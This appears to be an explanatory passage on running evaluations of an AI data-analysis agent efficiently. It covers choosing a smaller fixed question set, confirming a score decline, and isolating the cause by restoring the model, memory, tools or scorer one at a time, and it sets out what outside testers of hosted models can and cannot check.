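A large test may be too expensive to run in full every week. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026) studied 574 test runs of a data-analysis agent over 52 days, while its developers kept changing it. The full test had 519 questions and took about three hours. A fixed set of 200 questions, chosen to cover the whole range of difficulty, estimated the full score with an average error of 1.4 points, compared with 1.8 for 200 random questions. Reusing old results for questions that had recently been stable gave a much larger error of 4.6 points at about the same cost.

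They chose the fixed set for daily use partly because asking the same questions each time lets developers see which results have changed. They advise choosing the questions again after any major change to the model, prompts or tools, and running the full test from time to time. They did not measure how many real declines the smaller set would miss.

### After an alarm

The first step after an alarm is to repeat the test with fresh runs, because the weeks that set it off are likely to include some bad luck. To have an 80% chance of confirming a loss of one standard error, the bank needs roughly 3,100 runs, about eight times as many as in a weekly check. It should also read the failures to see whether the agent made wrong decisions or only changed its formatting.

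If the loss is real, the bank should run the old version of the agent on the same day, as it did when it compared the two models. If the old version has lost as many points, the cause is something the two versions share.

The bank can then restore one part at a time, leaving everything else in its current state:

| Part | How to restore it |
|---|---|
| Model | Call the earlier version, with the same reasoning settings, if the provider still offers it |
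| Memory | Load the copy saved with the baseline |
| Tools | Bring back the old harness and replay the recorded tool results |
| Scorer | Rescore the stored replies with the old scorer |

Restoring the scorer needs no new runs of the agent, so it makes sense to start there. Li found that deciding too soon can lead to the wrong diagnosis. After a real change that made the scorer stricter, a monitor that waited for 50 more items before deciding wrongly attributed the change to the product in 29 of 120 trials. When it waited for 300 items, it made this mistake in 10 trials. The bank tests in batches, so it can rescore all its marked replies at once instead of waiting.

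Sometimes two changes cause a loss only in combination. Suppose the score has fallen from 78% to 70%, and restoring either the old model or the old memory brings it back to 77%. Neither change should be blamed alone, because the new model may respond badly to a note in memory that had no effect on the old model. The bank can check this by testing the old agent with only the new model, and then with only the new memory. If neither change lowers the score by itself, the combination caused the loss.

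An outside tester of a hosted model can't carry out most of these steps. The tester can repeat the questions, rescore stored replies and call an earlier version while the provider still offers it, but can't bring back a retired model, confirm that a model name still refers to the same weights, or search the training data for leaked items. If the provider changes its hidden instructions, safety filters or servers, the tester sees only the combined result. The tester can therefore establish only that the service behaved differently on two dates, and the provider would have to explain why.
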